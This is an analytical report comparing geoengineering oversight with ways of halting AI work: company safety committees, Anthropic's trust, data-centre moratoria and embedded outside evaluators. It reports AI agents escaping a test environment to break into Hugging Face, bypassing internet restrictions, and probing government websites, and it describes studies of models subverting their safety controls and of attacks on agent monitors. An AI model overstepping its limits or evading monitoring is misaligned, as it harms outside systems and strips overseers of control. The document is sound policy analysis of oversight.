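OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Under the reorganisation of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024 and left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Delaware's attorney general, who had to be satisfied with the reorganisation, said in an October 2025 statement that the committee can require safety measures,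 up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

On paper this is close to a formal veto, much more than Harvard gave its committee, and Delaware's attorney general can hold OpenAI to the terms. There are three reasons for caution. The statement mentions halting a release but not a training run, so the power may come too late for a risk that arises inside the company. The Foundation's board decides who serves on the committee, and at the time of the reorganisation every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the committee has ever used its power. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025, he declined to say because the committee's proceedings are confidential. SCoPEx's committee published its advice, so anyone could see what it had recommended and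 whether Harvard complied.

The nonprofit's stronger power is to decide who runs the company, and it has been severely tested once. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but did not cite any particular danger from a model. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not maintain the decision against opposition from the staff and the company that supplied the computers, and any later board that considers stopping a valuable project against management's wishes will remember this.

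### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees, up to five people with no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors, and under the plan their share of the board would grow to a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors. The trustees elected Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

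Anthropic's trustees cannot forbid a training run. They can elect directors who might replace a chief executive who insisted on one, but this would take time, and a run may be over within months. SCoPEx's committee had no legal power, but it had more control over the Kiruna flight than the trustees have over any particular piece of work at Anthropic, because the SCoPEx team had promised to wait for its recommendation. The trust could well matter more over several years, since directors decide who leads the company and what its safety policy says. So far, the trust is known to have used its powers only to elect directors.

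### Written promises to stop

A company can also bind itself in advance. The closest AI equivalent to the Harvard team's promise not to fly was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Earlier versions had required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, so the trustees could advise on changes but not veto them.

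There is a serious argument for the change. If a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the careless one will build the most capable models, and the pause may have made things worse. Keutsch and Keith did not face this problem, because no one was competing with them to release chalk dust into the stratosphere. But under the new wording, the promise to stop applies only when stopping is easiest. A company with a long lead can pause more easily than companies in a close race, which are the most likely to cut corners.

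The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would halt further development of models that reached Critical, its highest level of danger, until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the most dangerous abilities reserved for a small group of testers. OpenAI evidently considered its safeguards sufficient, and it may have been right, but it had written the standard, tested the model and judged the result itself.

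### The halts of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies stopped some of their work anyway. They did so after their own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had broken into or probed outside computer systems.

| What stopped | When it became public | Who decided | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind | 18 August | OpenAI | Over; the large run restarted on 28 August |
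| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | 31 August | Anthropic | No public word that the evaluations have restarted |
| OpenAI's other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | By 25 September | OpenAI | No announced end |
| OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved, with no new date announced |

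Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. It can teach a model to pursue a goal by means its developers did not intend, so it was a sensible kind of training to pause. OpenAI gave its account of the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The September pause was much wider, and the press disagreed about its cause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an agent that got around internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and then paused the rest. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not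 reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

According to public accounts, management made all four decisions. Kolter's committee or Anthropic's trustees may have pressed for some of them in private, but no announcement presented a halt as an order from either body. The companies also decide when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, whereas the Harvard team in Sweden had to wait until other people were satisfied.

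The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that competition does not make stopping impossible. The two rivals gave up weeks of work, and OpenAI gave up a planned release, though no law forced them to. The halts are weaker evidence that the companies would stop in time. AI agents had already reached other people's computers when the companies acted, so managers were responding to embarrassment as well as danger, and the only pause with a known end date was short. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because OpenAI reportedly acted on test results before the public had the model.

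More companies may soon have safety committees. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for a board committee, internal controls and an outside auditor. Such a committee's power would depend on who controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg, who said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. A committee there could advise him to stop risky research, but he could replace its members if they insisted.

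## Owners of the site and local government

Unlike the oversight bodies that Harvard, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to set up for themselves, Alameda's city council had a say over the University of Washington's spray tests because the city is the landlord of the pier where the USS Hornet is docked. For AI, the nearest counterpart is control over the land, electricity and water needed by data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run their models. American towns and counties and the state of Texas used this control a great deal in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to what the chips compute.

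### How Alameda stopped the spraying

The researchers liked the Hornet because it had room for their equipment and its weather resembled conditions at sea. They relied on the museum to deal with the city. In Alameda Post's *City Halts Climate Experiment*, the museum's director, Laura Fies, said she had believed that its existing permits and lease covered the tests. Sarah Doherty, who directs the university's programme, later told the council that her team had made a similar assumption. According to an assessment the university published beforehand, the spray fell below the thresholds for state and local environmental permits. That may well have been right, but nobody had asked the city, the museum's landlord, for permission.

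*Alameda nixes climate geoengineering experiment to test technology* (CBS News) reports that the city's only warning was a message from the museum that a partner would be "misting" the flight deck to study "cloud" patterns. Mayor Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft learned from the New York Times that this was a geoengineering experiment. The team had sprayed on six days, ending on 5 April 2024. *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025) puts the total spraying time at about 20 minutes. On 4 May the city announced that it had ordered a halt, saying the Hornet's lease allowed only museum-related activities.

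The city then hired consultants in biology and hazardous materials. They examined whether breathing in the spray could harm people or animals, and whether it would contaminate the ground or the bay. They also checked the machine's noise, vibration and emissions against the rules protecting the habitat of the least tern, a seabird. Alameda Post reported that they found "little to no risk in the community or to wildlife" and no possible effect on local weather. City staff recommended letting the tests continue, perhaps with extra safeguards.

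After midnight on 5 June, the council took up the museum's request to resume the tests, and all five members voted against it. Trish Herrera Spencer said the community should not have to bear the risk, according to Karlamangla and Flavelle. Ashcraft wanted "clear and convincing evidence" and thought some of the university's information was incomplete or contradictory. Malia Vella objected to the council hearing the request at all, because approving the tests retroactively would reward the team for not disclosing them.

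Friends of the Earth, Biofuelwatch and the Indigenous Environmental Network, which had also told the Saami about Harvard's flight, were among the groups that pressed the city to refuse. In its letter, the network complained that the project had made no attempt to seek the consent of Indigenous peoples. Hughes and Rangani (2024), in *City of Alameda puts a stop to the University of Washington’s Marine*, write that the letter had a particularly strong effect on the councillors. They were campaigners themselves, and the city's published reasons do not include the lack of Indigenous consent, so it is hard to tell how much the letter mattered. The project's supporters included a young climate activist from Honduras, who told the council that the research could help countries like his, and the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who wrote in favour of a method he considered localised and reversible.

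### Whether the council overreacted

The refusal looks weak as a judgement about health. The city's own consultants had found almost no hazard, and if the councillors still had doubts, they could have required the air monitors that staff had proposed.

Vella's reason is better. If a team can start without telling anyone and get approval afterwards on the same terms, the next team has little reason to ask first. A regulator probably could not have refused on this ground, because it has to apply the limits in its rules and the spray apparently fell below them. A landlord can refuse a new use of its property because it distrusts the people involved or does not want the controversy. This power made Alameda's veto strong, but it also meant the veto did not depend on the test being dangerous. A council could use the same power against any harmless experiment that its residents disliked. David Keith,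 formerly of SCoPEx, made a similar point in 2025 when he said that if controversial research needed some kind of large-scale consensus first, "that means we don't research topics".

The case for the council became stronger in July 2025, when Hiar reported on more than 400 internal documents that his outlet, E&E News, had obtained from the university through a public records request. A 2023 research plan described a second experiment that would make clouds over 3,900 square miles of ocean, an area larger than Puerto Rico, off North America, Chile or south-central Africa. According to the plan, satellites would readily detect the changes in the clouds. The second experiment would use the same spraying technology as the Alameda test and go ahead only if that test succeeded. Together they would cost between $10 million and $20 million. The team had submitted the plan with a funding request to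 the Quadrature Climate Foundation, a charity associated with a London hedge fund, and hoped to use government ships and aircraft.

Other documents concerned what to tell people. Before a meeting with museum officials in August 2023, one member of the group, unnamed in the records, suggested getting help with an air-quality review but wrote "I'd avoid scaring them overly". That November, a communications strategist for SilverLining, the nonprofit that backed the project, told the team not to mention Alameda to a visiting National Public Radio (NPR) reporter. NPR later said that the researchers had discussed Alameda with the reporter anyway.

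Doherty replied in SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025), admitting that the team had waited too long to inform the public but "categorically" denying that it was working towards the larger experiment. In her view, Hiar had conflated theoretical descriptions of possible field studies with unrelated meetings about observing the atmosphere as it is now. She is right that the idea was not secret. Scientists had published proposals for ocean tests years earlier, and weeks before the vote Alameda Post printed the team's diagram of one. But a plan that names possible regions, estimates costs and goes to a funder is more than a theoretical description. The team probably wanted to run a larger test if the small one worked and somebody paid for it, though the records do not show that anyone had scheduled or approved one.

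None of this makes the salt spray more dangerous. Daniele Visioni, an atmospheric scientist at Cornell University, thought that even the ocean test would be unlikely to alter weather patterns. But Ashcraft had said at the meeting that she wanted to understand where the technology was "leading to", and the research plan would have largely answered her question. The council had not seen the plan, so it cannot have influenced the vote, but it does show that the council's distrust had some basis. The council might have done better to allow the small test on condition that the team published its longer-term plans.

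### Local refusals of data centres

Local governments have paused data centre development and asked questions during the pause, much as Alameda did with the spray machine. WTOP's *Two-year moratorium on data center development passes in Prince George’s Co* (2026) describes a decision in Maryland, where council members complained that nobody could tell them how the buildings would affect the county's water. WHQR's *On the heels of Cary's adopted data center moratorium, Raleigh City Council* (2026) reports that a North Carolina town's concerns include electricity, water, noise and the loss of trees. Guilford County, in the same state, scheduled a hearing on a moratorium although it had no applications to pause, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026).

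| Place | Vote | Length of pause | What the pause did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince George's County, Maryland | July 2026 | Two years | Anything smaller than "hyperscale", the largest class |
| Durham County, North Carolina | 24 August 2026 | Nine months | Sites under 100,000 square feet with closed-loop cooling and no diesel backup |
| Cary, North Carolina | Late August 2026 | 18 months | Small data centres already running |
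| Pima County, Arizona | 22 September 2026 | 120 days | Two projects already under way |
| Aurora, Colorado | 23 November 2026 | Until 30 September 2027 at the latest | Undeveloped land in the east of the city |

Aurora shows both the strength and the limits of local opposition. The city council rejected a pause on new data centres in August and again in October, but residents kept up the pressure. On the night the council approved a pause, the mayor announced that the developer Vantage had abandoned a 500-megawatt project, which would have been the largest announced in Colorado. Vantage withdrew before the city had refused anything, so this was a de facto veto like the one that ended SCoPEx. But Microsoft had applied to build another data centre a few hours before the pause took effect, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*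 (2026).

Councils also have less power over private land than Alameda had over its own pier. Charlotte, North Carolina, lets developers build data centres in eight of its zoning districts without the council's approval. The Goldwater Institute told Pima County that its pause was illegal and demanded that the county withdraw it.

The official grounds for these pauses rarely include AI itself, but voters may have it in mind. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes an exit poll from the November midterm elections in which most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed having a data centre in their community. The council in Denton, Texas, cited utility costs, the environment and grid reliability. Some councillors may be acting partly on a worry about AI that they cannot easily write into a zoning ordinance. Similarly,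 many of the objections in Alameda concerned cooling the planet, but the city's legal power came from a museum's lease.

### The Texas pause

Texas matters more than any one city because about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to go there, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On 3 August 2026 the governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's electricity regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection before approving any more (Abbott, 2026). Large users had asked for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests.

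The 474-gigawatt figure greatly overstates what the pause could delay. Thomas Gleeson, the regulator's chairman, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*). A 2025 state law requires developers to disclose whether they have filed similar requests elsewhere in Texas, which suggests that the queue counted some projects more than once.

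ERCOT responded by postponing Batch Zero, a study that would have set how much power each large project could have in every year from 2028 to 2032. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that ERCOT had planned to start the study by 2 September and deliver results in April 2027. The pause therefore affected computing capacity for 2028 and later, but not the chips already running. At Abilene, where Oracle supplies computing power to OpenAI, six of eight planned buildings were complete by September, with a capacity of about 618 megawatts. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, during the pause, though Oracle has not confirmed this.

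Developers also had ways around the order. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that companies were exempt if they generated their own electricity and stayed off the grid, and the order may not have covered about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's area. On 21 September Abbott also asked the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centres, which would have closed part of the gap because gas-fired generators need air permits. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, before ERCOT had reported its findings, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. One of the first permits appears to have gone to a $24 billion data centre project of Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

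By then Abbott had lost the election of 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027. She wants new projects to stop until the state has laws to protect residents and gives communities "a seat at the table", according to *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* (Energy News Beat) reports that she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval. Her pause, like Abbott's, would mostly affect models that companies hope to train some years from now.

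### Why a meter cannot identify a dangerous training run

In his letter, Abbott asked about public subsidies, electricity, water, effects on neighbours and ownership, but not about what the computers would do. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) notes that the order applied equally to AI, cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage. ERCOT's survey had more than 250 questions, and 95% of projects had answered by early December, but only six of the more than 400 projects were open to letting ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT had also planned to check some applicants' contracts with the companies that would use their buildings, which could show who would be using the chips but not what for.

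An electricity supplier can learn a little more from the load itself. Large training runs can make a site's demand rise and fall sharply as thousands of chips work in step, so a supplier with detailed readings might guess that someone is training a model. It could not learn which skills the training rewards or whether the company has adequate safeguards. Training a model to fold proteins could use the same amount of power as training one to break into networks. Nothing about OpenAI's data centres would have revealed the behaviour in internal tests that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

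Local officials may struggle even with the simpler task of checking electricity use. WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) reports that Larissa Williamson, a Durham County commissioner, said the county had no enforcement powers over electricity use and that she did not know how the county would hold data centres to the amounts they had certified.

### Writing safety into a lease or power contract

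A landowner could ask a tenant for more information than meter readings provide. Alameda's lease worked as a veto because it limited the Hornet to museum activities, and spraying salt for a climate study was arguably something else. An ordinary data centre lease permits computing, which includes dangerous training runs, so the owner would have to add a restriction. The lease might require the tenant to give notice before any run above a stated amount of computation, show that an independent assessor had approved its safeguards, and keep records for inspection. If the tenant failed to do so, the owner could suspend the work.

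In January 2025, President Biden signed an executive order offering federal land for frontier AI data centres. Their operators would have had to meet security standards and sign an agreement to collaborate on research with the government's AI Safety Institute, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. Such an agreement is weaker than a veto, but it would have put a safety condition into a lease. President Trump revoked the order that July. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to its diversity and climate requirements.

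The means of enforcing a power contract already exist. The 2025 Texas law requires utilities to cut off many large new users when the grid runs short of power. A contract could add another trigger, such as an order from a named safety authority, so that the utility would not have to judge the AI risk itself. But utilities generally have to serve similar customers on equal terms, so they would probably need a regulator's approval for such a clause. A sudden cut would also stop everything else at the site, including services unrelated to the dangerous run.

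A local permit seems the least promising place for a safety condition. Zoning deals with a building's effects on its surroundings, and a company would argue that the council has no authority over the software inside. Pima County's ordinary four-month pause has already drawn a legal threat, so a council that tried to regulate training runs should expect a lawsuit.

Any such clause would also have to bind everyone between the owner and the AI company. At Abilene, one company controls the land, another developed the buildings, Oracle rents them and OpenAI uses the chips. In Alameda, only the museum stood between the city and the researchers, yet the city still learned of the tests from a newspaper. A company with several sites could also schedule the run at one without the clause.

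Owners have little reason to ask for these terms. Aurora had been prepared to give Vantage's project up to $39 million in tax rebates, and a city that pays to attract a data centre is unlikely to insist on a condition that neighbouring cities don't require. A national government leasing out many sites could insist on the same clause at all of them. It would still need assessors who could examine the model before the run, and the company would have to give them access.

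## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A landlord or grid operator that attached a safety condition to a training run would need someone inside the company who could judge the run. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let in a few such people, called embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who usually work in the company's offices and have access to its staff, systems and records comparable to an employee's. They are much better placed than a city council to notice a dangerous run, but under the terms the companies and evaluators have published, they can only report what they find.

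### How evaluators got inside

Outside testers used to work remotely, running their tests on a model that a company gave them access to before its release. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints extracts from OpenAI's contracts with such testers. Testers had to submit anything they wanted to publish for written approval, and their results from an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offered to pay all of them and said that no payment depended on the results.

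Remote testing can show what a model can do, but not how the company uses it or whether anyone acts on the alarms it sets off. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), date the first embedded assessment to March 2026. In that assessment, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses.

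In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

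Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the break-in to argue for more permanent outside supervision. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he said that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He proposed a three-step plan, and Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. The other two steps concern coordination between companies and between governments.

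Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make such evaluations credible. They asked for:

- evaluators who are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings;
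- several evaluating organisations with different expertise, free to say where they disagree;
- openness about methods, findings and terms of access, with unfiltered communication to the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- access equal to that of the senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' data.

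The signatories did not ask for the power to stop anything, and Amodei did not offer it. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to spend enough time on safeguards, and he wanted evaluators to confirm that they had. That confirmation could become a condition for starting the next training run, but he did not say what should happen if the evaluators declined to give it.

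### What METR can see at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access on roughly the terms it had promised. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish their conclusions.

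Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network). The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third may matter more as models change. A new design can make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, and METR might want to know about that before anyone trains a large model with that design.

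The agreement gives METR more freedom to publish than OpenAI's testers had in 2025. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

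Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Anthropic has said it may move SecureBio up after the current review. Anthropic decides which evaluators get access and how much, and the lowest tier resembles OpenAI's old contracts.

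### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation would examine something different.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the project will study subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own safety training or the controls on it or its successors. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will have access to training data, records of training runs, including rewards and reasoning, and intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed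 six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring.

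Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in models after their main training. Goodfire, which develops ways to examine how models work internally, will monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers correct them. Goodfire's work is mainly for those researchers, but it will also publish some findings.

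Critics replied that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the staff's Slack. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

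The critics are right that the agreements fall short of the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four organisations were well chosen and welcomed the agreements, but pointed out that none of them covers the main job Amodei had described, checking whether a company follows its own safety rules. This gap matters more than any limit on Slack access, because an evaluator can study one training run very well and never learn that managers had waived a required review of another.

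Charnock and her or his co-authors had tried to anticipate these arguments by setting out seven design questions for embedded assessments.

Two of them, on length and timing, share a row in the table below. The seventh, escalation, needs more discussion than a table allows.

| Question | Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment | Risks, incidents and company practices | One agreed subject for each evaluator |
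| How do they get information? | Access equal to that of staff who do similar work | Close to that, with three exclusions | Selected models, records and staff |
| How long do they stay, and when? | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| What terms apply? | Terms on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance | The top one of three tiers | A separate agreement for each evaluator |
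| What becomes public? | A detailed report at least every quarter | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Reports after redaction, with further limits |

Anthropic follows the recommendations much more closely than OpenAI does, but only with one evaluator. OpenAI's agreements are pilots, and it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, so this may change in a year.

### Whether an evaluator can stop a run

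Escalation is what evaluators do when they find something serious and the company doesn't respond. Charnock and colleagues list four possibilities: no formal procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, and a government body. They recommend making a senior employee accountable for the response and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or an equivalent. They would add reports to government later, as the practice matures, for cases where everything else has failed. At each level, the evaluator passes the problem to someone else, who decides whether to stop the work.

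Transluce has published the most detail about its escalation route. Disagreements over access or redactions go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report. Since the committee can halt a release, this is the nearest any of these evaluators comes to a formal veto. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests were missing widespread deception, it could take the evidence to the one body with a recognised power to act on it, without OpenAI's managers editing it first.

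The route has two weaknesses. The committee has no known power over training runs, and the public might never learn that it had received a warning and done nothing. Charnock and colleagues name Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a possible recipient of concerns at the company, but the Trust could not forbid a run either.

An evaluator with no formal power to stop work might still stop it by threatening to leave. If METR left Anthropic, that would be very embarrassing for a company that presents itself as the careful one. But METR could leave only once, and afterwards it would no longer see what the company was doing. The threat is probably most useful in arguments over access, where a company wants to say that it has evaluators.

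Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but lack the supervisors' power. Bank examiners in the United States work for agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Meat inspection, another precedent in the GovAI paper, is stricter still, because an American slaughterhouse cannot sell meat that government inspectors have not passed. Those inspectors have government authority, whereas METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it.

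### Money and independence

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credit from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Transluce is also working without pay at OpenAI, which pays for computing and provides devices and desks. Working without pay removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an organisation that exists to examine frontier models still needs the companies to keep admitting it. Reuters reports that experts worry about this because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

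Accenture, a global consultancy, is a harder case. Anthropic is working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. In its October post, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture clearly doesn't depend on Anthropic, since its annual revenue is around $70 billion. But in December 2025 the two companies had announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude so that they could help clients adopt it. The signatories of the open letter wanted evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the company, and Accenture seems to fail that condition even if it isn't paid for the evaluations. It would lose some of its own sales if it found that Claude was unsafe.

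Anthropic could reply that large audit firms also advise companies, and that a consultancy has staff and expertise that small nonprofits lack. That is a reasonable argument for hiring Accenture to test safeguards, but a weak one for relying on its public verdict. Anthropic has so far given METR the broadest access.

Goodfire is probably better described as a supplier than as an evaluator, since it is at OpenAI mainly to help researchers there improve their models. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He took the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but thought its agreement with OpenAI looked much like contract work.

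### Editorial control and the dismissals

OpenAI can redact intellectual property and other non-public information from Transluce's report, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit, because Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and an unreleased model can still cause harm inside the company or escape from it. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list which access requests OpenAI granted or declined.

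Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. A worried employee usually knows things that aren't in any document, and this rule can let OpenAI decide whether the public hears them. OpenAI could defend the rule as a guard against gossip and misunderstanding.

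The rule matters more because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He did not judge whether the dismissals were justified, but thought they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. All three researchers said the November agreements made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the talks were necessary after Altman's public promise.

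In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary for Fortune, Koch (2026) treated the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Karl Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he was unlikely to take the company's side. The public evidence does not show whether the three researchers broke a reasonable confidentiality rule or whether OpenAI used the rule to punish them. Either way, the dismissals probably gave their former colleagues good reason to say only what is safe. The open letter's protection from retaliation would not help these employees, since it covers the evaluators and not the staff who speak to them.

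### Publication as a lever

Evaluators have no power to stop work, so they depend on what happens after they publish. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI carrying out AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and said that METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

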